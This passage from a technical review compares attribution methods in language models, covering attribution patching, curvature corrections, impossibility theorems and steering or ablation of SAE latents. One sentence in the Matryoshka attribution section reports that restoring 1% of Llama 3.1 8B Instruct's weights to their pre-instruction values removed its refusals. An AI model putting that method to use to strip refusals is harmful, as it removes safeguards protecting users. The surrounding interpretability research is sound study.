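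They tested the resulting method, AtP*, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name Barcelona's country, and the patches came from the same prompt about Beijing. They counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the two fixes improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages of text.

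One of the alternatives patched random subsets of components, which is essentially a regression on random on/off settings. Gradients were therefore more efficient for finding components that matter individually, but in COAR's tests regression better predicted the effect of removing many components at once. Kramár and colleagues evaluated only rankings, so their results don't show whether the estimated effects were the right size.

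Other work, including a 2024 method by Hanna and colleagues, adapted integrated gradients to language models. For a single component, averaging the gradient along the whole edit removes the remainder, except for the error from using a finite number of steps. If the path changes all components together, a component's score can again differ from the effect of patching it alone.

### Curvature corrections

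The next step was to estimate the remainder itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split it into two parts:

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) = \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta + \Phi$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $\Phi$ shrinks like the cube of the edit's size if the second derivatives change smoothly. The middle term measures how the gradient starts to change along the edit. We can compute it without building the whole matrix by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and the edit.

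A curvature correction has to use the curvature of the whole downstream network. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature had errors above 750%, so they were worse than no correction.

Dividing the size of the middle term by the size of the first-order effect gives a reliability score. For zero-ablation in the toy model, the score is 9/18 = 0.5, which equals the error as a share of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged ones had errors that large.

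Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. In indirect-object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the Greater-Than task, it completes a range of years with a later year. The error is averaged over the five attention heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. The multi-step correction splits the edit into five smaller edits and corrects each one.

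| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
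| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, because the edits were too large for a second-order approximation.

The errors on factual completion are harder to explain. Both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. On Pythia-410M they agree with each other, yet both have errors of around 64%. On the indirect-object task, integrated gradients with 35 steps had an error above 18% for the same model. Either the gradient changes very abruptly along these edits, or something besides curvature contributes to the errors.

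The amount of compute required is a bigger objection. Each component needs its own correction, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes. Activation patching measures a component's exact effect in one forward pass, so measuring the effect seems to take less compute than correcting the estimate. The reliability score needs the same calculation as the correction. Zhang and Wang's analysis is therefore more useful for understanding the errors than for fixing them one component at a time.

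### Corrections from a few exact patches

An overlapping team later used exact patches to correct the estimates for neurons they hadn't patched. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that many of the errors on one prompt have the same sign. They patched a small representative sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. They used their remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

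With 256 patches per layer on Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since taking the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur across prompts, so the team measured each attention head's average error on one set of prompts and used it to correct the gradient estimates of average effects on others. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the indirect-object task, it raised the error by 52% in one of them, probably because the measured prompts weren't representative. Using the same measurements to estimate the average effects without the gradients gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as using them to correct the gradients.

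### Close agreement on small components

Gradients and interventions sometimes agree closely. For Gemma 2 2B on the Greater-Than task, the error was 7.4% without any correction. This test covered only 50 prompts, and Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens, which complicates comparison with other models.

The accuracy of gradient estimates for individual neurons depends heavily on the task. On a subject–verb agreement task with Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues needed to patch only 32 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, because the gradient estimates for the other neurons were accurate enough to keep. Reaching the same accuracy took 2,416 patches on the indirect-object task and 5,664 on factual completion.

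Rankings can also be mostly right when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. On factual completion with Gemma 2 2B, attribution patching had an error of 52%, but its ranking of attention heads had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.72 with the true ranking. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, it found 95% of the 20 most important heads, but it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked that head 27th instead of 7th.

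Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better on small components such as neurons than on whole layers, because patching a layer is a much larger edit. A test on π0.5, a model that controls robots, fits this expectation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.09 between the estimated and actual effects of patching the model's layers. Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for prompts with altered directions than for any other alteration, but the actual effect was negative.

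### Matryoshka attribution

Gradients can also guide a search for a set of components that work together, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, propose. Each component starts with a score of zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random number k of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting larger weights.
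3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its normal value and its value on a second prompt. A larger weight keeps more of the normal value.
4. Measure how well the model preserves its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

The first gradient with respect to the scores is a centred version of gradient times input, evaluated on the mixed activations. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a centred version of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores diverge from both methods, because each update changes the mixed activations on which the next gradient is computed.

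On the hidden test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest with their values on another prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains, averaged over different numbers of kept components. A selection that always matched the intact model would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means keeping only the selected components greatly exaggerates the preference. The ranking is very good at separating components that support the answer from those that oppose it, but the score doesn't measure how accurately the method predicts individual effects.

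Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure, based on how often the kept components still give the right answer. They also applied the method to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values before instruction training removed the model's refusals while preserving its capabilities.

### The impossibility theorems

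Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't rely on the slope at one point, but they lose information about that slope. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such methods can do no better than guessing when used to predict the effect of changing a feature.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change from the baseline output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

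An example with one feature shows the problem. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. All three models below output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each.

| Model | Score from any complete method | Gradient at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | No change |
| $\min(3x, 2 - x)$ | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

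The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a flexible enough class of models includes one with both, because the function can bend between the neighbourhood of the input and the baseline to produce the required score. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of correctly recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

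$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves a total of 1, so the score gives no guaranteed advantage over it.

This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing on almost every test of whether the output rose with a feature or was sensitive to it at all. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

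The gradient always measures sensitivity to small enough changes, but the theorem doesn't make it reliable for larger ones. Complete methods can still be useful despite the theorem, since integrated gradients correctly predicted the effect of the joint removal in the saturated example. The theorem applies to KernelSHAP because KernelSHAP computes Shapley values. It usually doesn't apply to a dataset regression, because the residual breaks completeness, but the regression's scores aren't guaranteed to predict the effect of a change either.

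Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and running the model repeatedly to solve it. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of a feature, and we want to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such a change at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, and a similar test on ten features at once takes roughly 20,000. But testing one particular edit takes only a single run.

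Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, because it learns a ranking and directly optimises a chosen task. This seems right, but it means the ranking is evidence only about that task. If the task is choosing which components to keep, we can't tell from a component's rank whether slightly increasing its activation would raise the output.

### Choosing an intervention

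Running the intervention removes the approximation error, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value, and that choice can change even the sign of the effect. For $F = 4x - x^2$ at $x = 3$, setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 3. Setting it to a mean of 2 raises the output by 1, and patching in a value of 1 from another prompt leaves the output unchanged.

The effect of an intervention also depends on which prompt it starts from. Most of the experiments above start from the original prompt and patch in a value from another one, which tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers can also start from the other prompt and restore the original value, which tests whether the component is sufficient. In the saturated model, starting from (1, 1) and removing one feature has no effect, but starting from (0, 0) and restoring one raises the output from 0 to 1. For $F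 = x_1 x_2$, removing one feature lowers the output by 1 and restoring one has no effect.

A researcher also has to decide how many components to change at once. Ablating one at a time misses the joint effect in the saturated model, but testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. The same problem arises across token positions, for example when a prompt mentions a name twice and either mention is enough to produce the answer.

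Patching a direction instead of a whole activation also requires choosing the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can appear to carry a concept by combining two unrelated directions. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 on one kind of prompt and 1 on another, the second is always 0, and the model's output equals the second coordinate. Swapping the whole activation (−1, 0) for (1, 0) leaves the output at 0. But patching only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the output rises to 1. The effect is real, and the gradient predicts it exactly, but the patch changes a coordinate that never varies on these prompts, so it isn't evidence of how the model normally distinguishes them.

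In *Whose Effect Is It?*, two interventions on language models influenced the output by different routes. Holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a whole activation. Swapping along a learned direction had an additional effect that came largely through the attention weights.

### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also understate what a component was doing, because later layers may respond to its removal. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the hydra effect. Suppose a component has activation $a = 1$ and contributes that amount to the output, while a later component adds $\max(0,\ 0.8 - a)$:

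$$F = a + \max(0,\ 0.8 - a)$$

The later component contributes nothing at first, and the output is 1. Ablating the first component makes the later one contribute 0.8, so the output falls by only 0.2.

The gradient at $a = 1$ is 1, which predicts a fall of 1. It does not reflect the compensation because the later component responds only after $a$ falls below 0.8. If the later component contributed $0.8(1 - a)$, it would respond to any change, so the gradient would be 0.2 and the prediction would be exact. Gradients can therefore account for compensation, but only if small changes trigger it.

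Holding the later component at its original value while ablating the first one gives the direct effect, which is −1 in both versions. The direct effect better describes what the first component contributed on the original run, while the total effect of −0.2 is the relevant figure for someone who plans to switch it off. However, Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are zero for components that influence the answer only by passing information to other components, including every component at tokens before the last one.

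## Measured comparisons on language-model features

Small worked models show how regression scores and gradients can go wrong, but not how large the errors are in real language models. Guo and colleagues compared both with the measured effects of steering and ablation in four language models, and gradients predicted those effects much better. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that gradient-based scores mostly predicted the effects of interventions poorly. They took the gradients of a probe fitted to the language model's activations, not of the language model itself, so their result is compatible with Guo and colleagues'.

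### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE at a layer near the middle. Five of their eleven tasks tested factual recall, such as naming a country's capital or a person's occupation. The other six covered antonyms, last letters, addition, subtraction, indirect-object identification and completing a pattern from examples in the prompt. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

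The measurements used 1,755 prompts separate from the 7,063 used to select the latents. This guards against latents that stood out on the selection prompts only by chance.

Guo and colleagues selected most of the tested latents using FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlations between features. FDFI fits a penalised regression to latent activations averaged over token positions, transforms the latents into uncorrelated variables, scores those variables, and maps the scores back to the original latents. They kept the latents whose scores were significantly above zero. This gave 756 usable latent-task pairs, 457 from Gemma 2 9B and only 23 from Llama.

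The ranking in the earlier example, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", came from FDFI, which had selected 39 latents for that task. Ablating its top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as ablating its 23rd, but changed the probability of "Turkish" much less. The top-ranked latent therefore had a smaller effect because the model was insensitive to the direction of the edit on that prompt, not because the edit was too small.

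### Size of the gap

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of score by their predictions for steering by one unit along a latent's direction at the last token. The regression's prediction is the coefficient, and the gradient's is the average slope along the direction. The table gives medians over the latents that FDFI selected.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
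| Latent–task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| First-order effect as a share of the coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Stein residual as a share of the coefficient | 61% | 92% | 73% | 58% |
| Omitted-variable term as a share of the coefficient | 51% | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| Share in the top row expected from noise alone | 22.6% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 17.0% |

All the shares are unsigned. The regression coefficient was typically 22 to 36 times as large as the first-order effect. The Stein residual, which reflects the model's curvature, and the omitted-variable term, which reflects correlated activations, were both large, so neither can explain the gap alone. The third term of the identity, the edit-gradient covariance, is zero for steering.

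The last row of the table matters for interpreting these ratios. The regressions used groups of at most eleven prompts, so their coefficients were noisy. Even if every true coefficient equalled the first-order effect, sampling error would make most estimates much too large in magnitude, with either sign. Guo and colleagues simulated this case 20,000 times per model, and the simulated median was always above the observed one.

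Noise can't explain the whole gap. But in the simulations, noise alone made the typical coefficient 4 to 15 times as large as the first-order effect, so it may account for much of the reported ratio. The simulations may overstate the noise, though, because their standard errors include real differences between groups of prompts. When the pairs were tested individually, the gap was significant for 227 of the 756.

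The evidence on signs is weaker. The coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of pairs, depending on the model, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. The 141 pairs in which both quantities differed significantly from zero are a better test, and the signs were opposite in 27 of them (19%).

Changing the regression's inputs could also reverse a coefficient's sign. When Guo and colleagues added the latent's values at neighbouring tokens to the regression, the coefficient for the last token changed sign in 108 of 361 pairs. The first-order effect stayed the same, because it doesn't depend on which variables the regression includes.

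Guo and colleagues also found the gap with a second SAE at the same layer in the Gemma and Llama models, this time choosing the latents with the largest coefficients. The median first-order effect was below 1% of the coefficient with both SAEs. They left GPT-2 out of this check because its alternative SAE reconstructed the activations too poorly.

### Steering from small steps to large ones

A gap between two predictions doesn't show which is right. To find out, Guo and colleagues took up to ten latents per task with the largest coefficients, 380 pairs in all, and steered the models along their directions. They moved the activations by the same distance $\varepsilon$ both ways and computed

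$$T = \frac{F(h + \varepsilon d) - F(h - \varepsilon d)}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction. The distance was a quarter of the standard deviation of $d \cdot h$ within groups of prompts.

The first-order effect had the same sign as $T$ in all 380 pairs, and the median ratio between them was 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. The regression coefficients were roughly 130 to 400 times too large and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of pairs. Noise alone would have made the coefficients for these latents roughly 30 to 100 times too large.

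The agreement with the gradient was close to guaranteed, because a gradient is the rate of change over very small steps, and these steps changed the probability of the answer by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%. The result is a check that the gradients were computed correctly, and it confirms that the coefficients were poor estimates of local effects. It doesn't show that gradients predict the effects of edits of a practical size.

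After seeing their aggregate results, Guo and colleagues added larger steps, scaled to each latent's maximum activation in the evaluation prompts. The next table gives the range across the four models for the latents that FDFI selected.

| Distance steered | First-order effect closer to T than the coefficient | First-order effect off by more than half its size |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | 98–100% of pairs | 4–24% of pairs |
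| Five times the maximum | 95–100% of pairs | 65–74% of pairs |

At the maximum activation, the first-order effect had the right sign for 95% to 98% of pairs, compared with 65% to 83% for the coefficient. These edits were large enough to change the model's top-ranked first answer token in 5% to 22% of cases. At five times the maximum, the gradient was usually a poor estimate, but the coefficient was almost always worse.

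However, steering in both directions makes this test easier for the gradient to pass. In the toy model $F = x^2$ at $x = 3$, moving by 3 each way gives $T = (36 - 0)/6 = 6$, which equals the gradient exactly. But moving only downwards lowers the output by 9, while the gradient predicts a fall of 18. The symmetric difference cancels quadratic curvature, so a gradient that closely matches $T$ may still mispredict the effect of an edit in one direction. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't assess one-sided effects.

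### Ablations and the token that the probe reads

Ablation moves a latent in only one direction, so curvature can't cancel in this way. Guo and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero at every token except the first and compared the change in the output with both predictions. The gradient prediction used the gradient on the same prompt.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
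| Gradient predicted the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Regression predicted the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

These figures leave out ablations that had no effect. The gradient also had a lower average error in all four models. The ablation results are stronger evidence than the results from small steering steps, because an ablation removes the latent's entire activation.

Random guessing would get about half the signs right, so the regression's figures need some explanation. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts a change of exactly zero for any latent that never fires there, and the scoring rule counts zero as a wrong sign. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30% of the latents that FDFI selected never fired on the last token but still had a non-negligible first-order effect.

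A fairer test of the regression's signs uses only the latents for which neither prediction was negligible. Among these, the regression's prediction had the same sign as the average first-order effect for 13 of 24 latents in GPT-2, 81 of 107 in Gemma 2 2B, 106 of 180 in Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 20 in Llama. That is 66% overall, which is better than chance but far from reliable. This comparison does not check the signs against the measured ablations. Where the signs matched, the regression's prediction was typically 7.5 to 11 times as large as the first-order effect.

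Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to values averaged over token positions, which removed most of the blind spot. These probes still overstated the first-order effects overall, so reading the wrong token doesn't fully explain the gap.

Mean-ablation changes a latent's value at the last token even where the latent is inactive, so the exact zeros disappear. The regression's predictions still differed from the first-order effects. The Stein residual made up 38% to 51% of the combined size of the three terms, depending on the model, and the omitted-variable term made up most of the rest.

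Guo and colleagues fixed the rules for several of these tests in advance, including the comparison of coefficients with first-order effects, the small steering steps and the single-latent ablations. They also planned in advance to ablate each task's selected latents together, and the gradient predicted the joint effect better than the regression did in every model. After seeing the aggregate results, they designed the noise simulation, the larger steps, the breakdown by token position and the averaged probes. These later analyses help explain the gap, but they deserve less weight as tests.

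### Choosing latents by their predicted effects

Researchers often care more about which latents to edit than about the exact size of each effect. Guo and colleagues therefore tested whether each score gave its highest rank to the latent with the largest steering effect at its maximum activation. Among the latents FDFI had selected, the first-order effect ranked that latent first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, FDFI's own score in three, and the regression coefficient in one.

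In another test, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents per task on one part of the data, then ablated the chosen set on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by first-order effect had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. In most combinations, they also had larger average effects than the sets chosen by differences of class means.

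FDFI was more competitive with the gradient-based method. The gradient-based sets had larger effects in GPT-2, Gemma 2 9B and Llama, by 0.29, 1.38 and 0.21 standard deviations of the output, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, the FDFI sets had larger effects, by 0.21 standard deviations. So a method that never computes the language model's gradients can sometimes choose the more influential set, even though its scores don't predict the size of the effects.

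Both selection tests were post hoc, and both favor latents with large effects. The first-order effect estimates the size of those effects, so it is unsurprising that the gradient did better. The held-out result shows that its advantage carries over to new prompts. But a large effect isn't always useful, since a latent can lower the probability of the right answer by disrupting the model's processing in general.

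### Sentiment scores in GPT-2

In an experiment published in October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small and SST-2, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews labeled positive or negative. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts a review's label from the activations of 32,768 SAE latents at the last token. A small neural network with one hidden layer served as a second probe. On validation reviews, the logistic regression was right 76% of the time and the neural network 74%.

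They then computed three scores for each latent: the Shapley value, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the latent's departure from its mean. All three explain the probe's output, and computing them does not involve differentiating GPT-2. The logistic regression is linear before its final conversion to a probability, so its gradient there is the probe weight and all three scores reduce to the centred contribution.

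The interventions, by contrast, changed GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one latent at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". A logit is a word's raw score before conversion to a probability. They tested 116 latents that had a nonzero weight in the logistic regression and were active on at least 5% of reviews. The table gives rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, and the measured effects of steering at the last token. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

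| Probe and score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all three averaged scores | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression, probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network, Shapley values | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times departure from the mean | 0.20 | −0.03 |

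For the neural network, the scores agreed with one another much better than with the interventions. Their pairwise correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that they identify causes. That seems right, because all the methods explained the same probe and would share any error that came from the probe's failure to match GPT-2.

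#### Why the probe weights predicted direction better

The probe weights correlated at 0.41 with the signed effects, while the averaged scores from the same probe showed almost no correlation. The difference is probably due more to the averaging than to any weakness of Shapley values or gradients.

A centred contribution averages zero over the data that supply the mean. Xie and Al-Moubayed took the mean from 100 training reviews and averaged the scores over 2,000 held-out reviews. The averaged score of latent j is therefore

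$$w_j \big(\bar{x}_j^{\text{held-out}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{training}}\big)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe weight. Both means come from random samples of the same dataset, so the difference between them is mostly sampling error. Its sign is close to random, and multiplying the weight by it destroys most of the weight's information about direction.

The size of the averaged score can still be informative. Sampling error tends to be larger for latents that vary more, and Xie and Al-Moubayed steered latents further when their activations were normally stronger. Some of the 0.26 correlation with effect size may therefore come from the latents' scale.

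A correlation of 0.41 is moderate. If the weights and effects were both roughly normal around zero, their signs would match about 64% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' small-step steering tests, the coefficients had the right sign for 50% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model. Both papers' results suggest that regression coefficients carry some information about the direction of an effect but often have the wrong sign.

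Xie and Al-Moubayed fitted one regression to all the latents together, using 47,144 reviews, which may also have helped their weights because it should reduce both noise and omitted-variable bias. Guo and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each latent in very small groups. However, Xie and Al-Moubayed's probe predicted human labels, while they measured the interventions' effects on a difference between two of GPT-2's logits, so even a perfect probe might not have predicted those effects.

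The results are also sensitive to the choice of latents. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test on ten random draws of 20 latents, and no correlation remained significant after correction across all the draws. Their experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task, and doesn't test how well GPT-2's own gradients would have predicted the same interventions.

### Scores for one review and averaged scores

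Averaging over reviews might hide what a latent does in a particular review. To test this, Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated separate Shapley values for each of 100 reviews. For each review, they took the 20 latents with the largest scores on that review and the 20 with the largest averaged scores, ablated them one at a time, and correlated the effects with both kinds of score. The table gives mean correlations, with signs set so that a positive correlation means a correct prediction.

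| Probe | What the score predicts | Latents included | Scores for that review | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Size | All | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Logistic regression | Size | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | Direction | All | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Logistic regression | Direction | Active only | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size | All | 0.35 | −0.22 |
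| Neural network | Size | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | All | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network | Direction | Active only | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When all latents were included, scores for the individual review appeared to predict effect sizes much better than averaged scores did. Most of that advantage came from reflecting which latents were active. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, and many latents with large averaged scores are inactive in any one review. Among active latents, the individual scores had no advantage for the logistic regression and did worse than the averaged scores for the neural network.

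The advantage in predicting direction remained. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that individual scores contain directional information that averaging destroys, and that size and direction need separate tests. Separate tests are sensible, but the evidence for good directional predictions is weaker than this advantage suggests.

The individual scores correlated with direction at only 0.09 to 0.14. Most of the gap between them and the averaged scores came from the averaged scores' negative correlations, so reversing the signs of the averaged scores would have made them the better predictors. For the logistic regression, those signs depend largely on sampling error. The same averaged scores were also used for all 100 reviews, so one unlucky set of signs could have produced a negative correlation in most of them. Repeating the test with different samples of training reviews would show whether the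 pattern is stable.

The individual scores avoid this problem. A latent that is inactive on most reviews has a mean near zero, so when it fires, its activation is usually above the mean and its logistic-regression score has the same sign as its weight. The individual scores may predict direction simply because they preserve that sign.

### Adding and removing a sentiment word

Ordinary reviews aren't labeled with the latents that matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences in ways that should have a known effect on sentiment. In one set of sentence pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word. In the other, they appended a clause of the form "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether latents whose activations had changed received higher scores than randomly chosen ones.

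The metric is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a changed latent outranks a comparison latent. Random scores would get 0.5. For insertions, the Shapley values got 0.79 and the probe weights got 0.61. For deletions, they got 0.52 and 0.50 respectively.

GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the model responded to most deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many latents, each of which changes too little to detect. They infer that attribution methods detect the presence of an influence better than its absence.

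The design of the edits offers a simpler explanation. The inserted clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the only token the probe read, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. All the insertions also used nearly the same wording, so they may have changed many of the same latents each time. This would explain why averaged scores did as well as individual ones on insertions (0.79 for both), even though an averaged score is the same for every sentence and so contains no information about the particular edit. Inserting the clause at the start of the sentence would help separate these explanations.

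### Choosing latents by activation

Guo and colleagues cite Cho, Wu and Koshiyama's *CorrSteer* (2026) as an example of a method that uses correlations for steering. But a latent's activation pattern doesn't always match its effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) that distinguishes "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from "output features", which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. How well a latent works for steering depends on which kind it is, and selecting latents by activation alone can miss those with the desired effect.

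Selecting latents by activation can still find ones that matter. In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, with three types of SAE and four tasks that require the model to use information or follow a pattern from the prompt. In the copying task, for example, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to continue the second copy by repeating the word that came next in the first. Other tasks used labels or rules invented for the prompt, and one used translation.

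They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly and that met a similar requirement within most families of related prompts. They then ablated all the selected latents at the last token and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. As controls, they ablated 20 sets of other latents with similar activation frequencies and strengths. The results for TopK SAEs, one type of SAE, were as follows.

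| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Average accuracy with control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labels defined in the prompt | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy before ablation was 100%, because the test used only examples that the model had answered correctly. Ablating the selected latents lowered accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The smallest difference was for copying with a ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected latents and 98.3% after ablating the controls. The controls may not have matched the selected latents perfectly, since any latent that met all the activity requirements would already have been selected.

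These latents fire on nearly every prompt in the task, so a regression on whether they fire might have missed some of them. Selecting for consistent activity worked because the researchers wanted to know what the task depends on, not what distinguishes one prompt from another.

The same latents would be hard to use for steering. Hoang and colleagues ablated each one separately on up to 64 prompts and recorded how the logit of every word in the vocabulary changed. Of the 239 selections across tasks and SAEs, only three produced changes that pointed consistently in one direction. For most of the others, the changes were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

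Choosing latents by intervention didn't solve this problem. Hoang and colleagues also studied latents selected for their effect on which country the model associates with a city. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data to analyse, only 25 had effects in a consistent direction.

The inconsistency makes sense for the copying task. A useful latent should raise the logit of "apple" when the model must copy "apple", and the logit of "car" when it must copy "car". Its effect on any one word's logit would then vary from prompt to prompt, even if it always made the correct answer more likely. A regression on the logit of "apple" could miss such a latent, while a regression on the log-probability of the correct answer might find it if the latent's activation varied enough.
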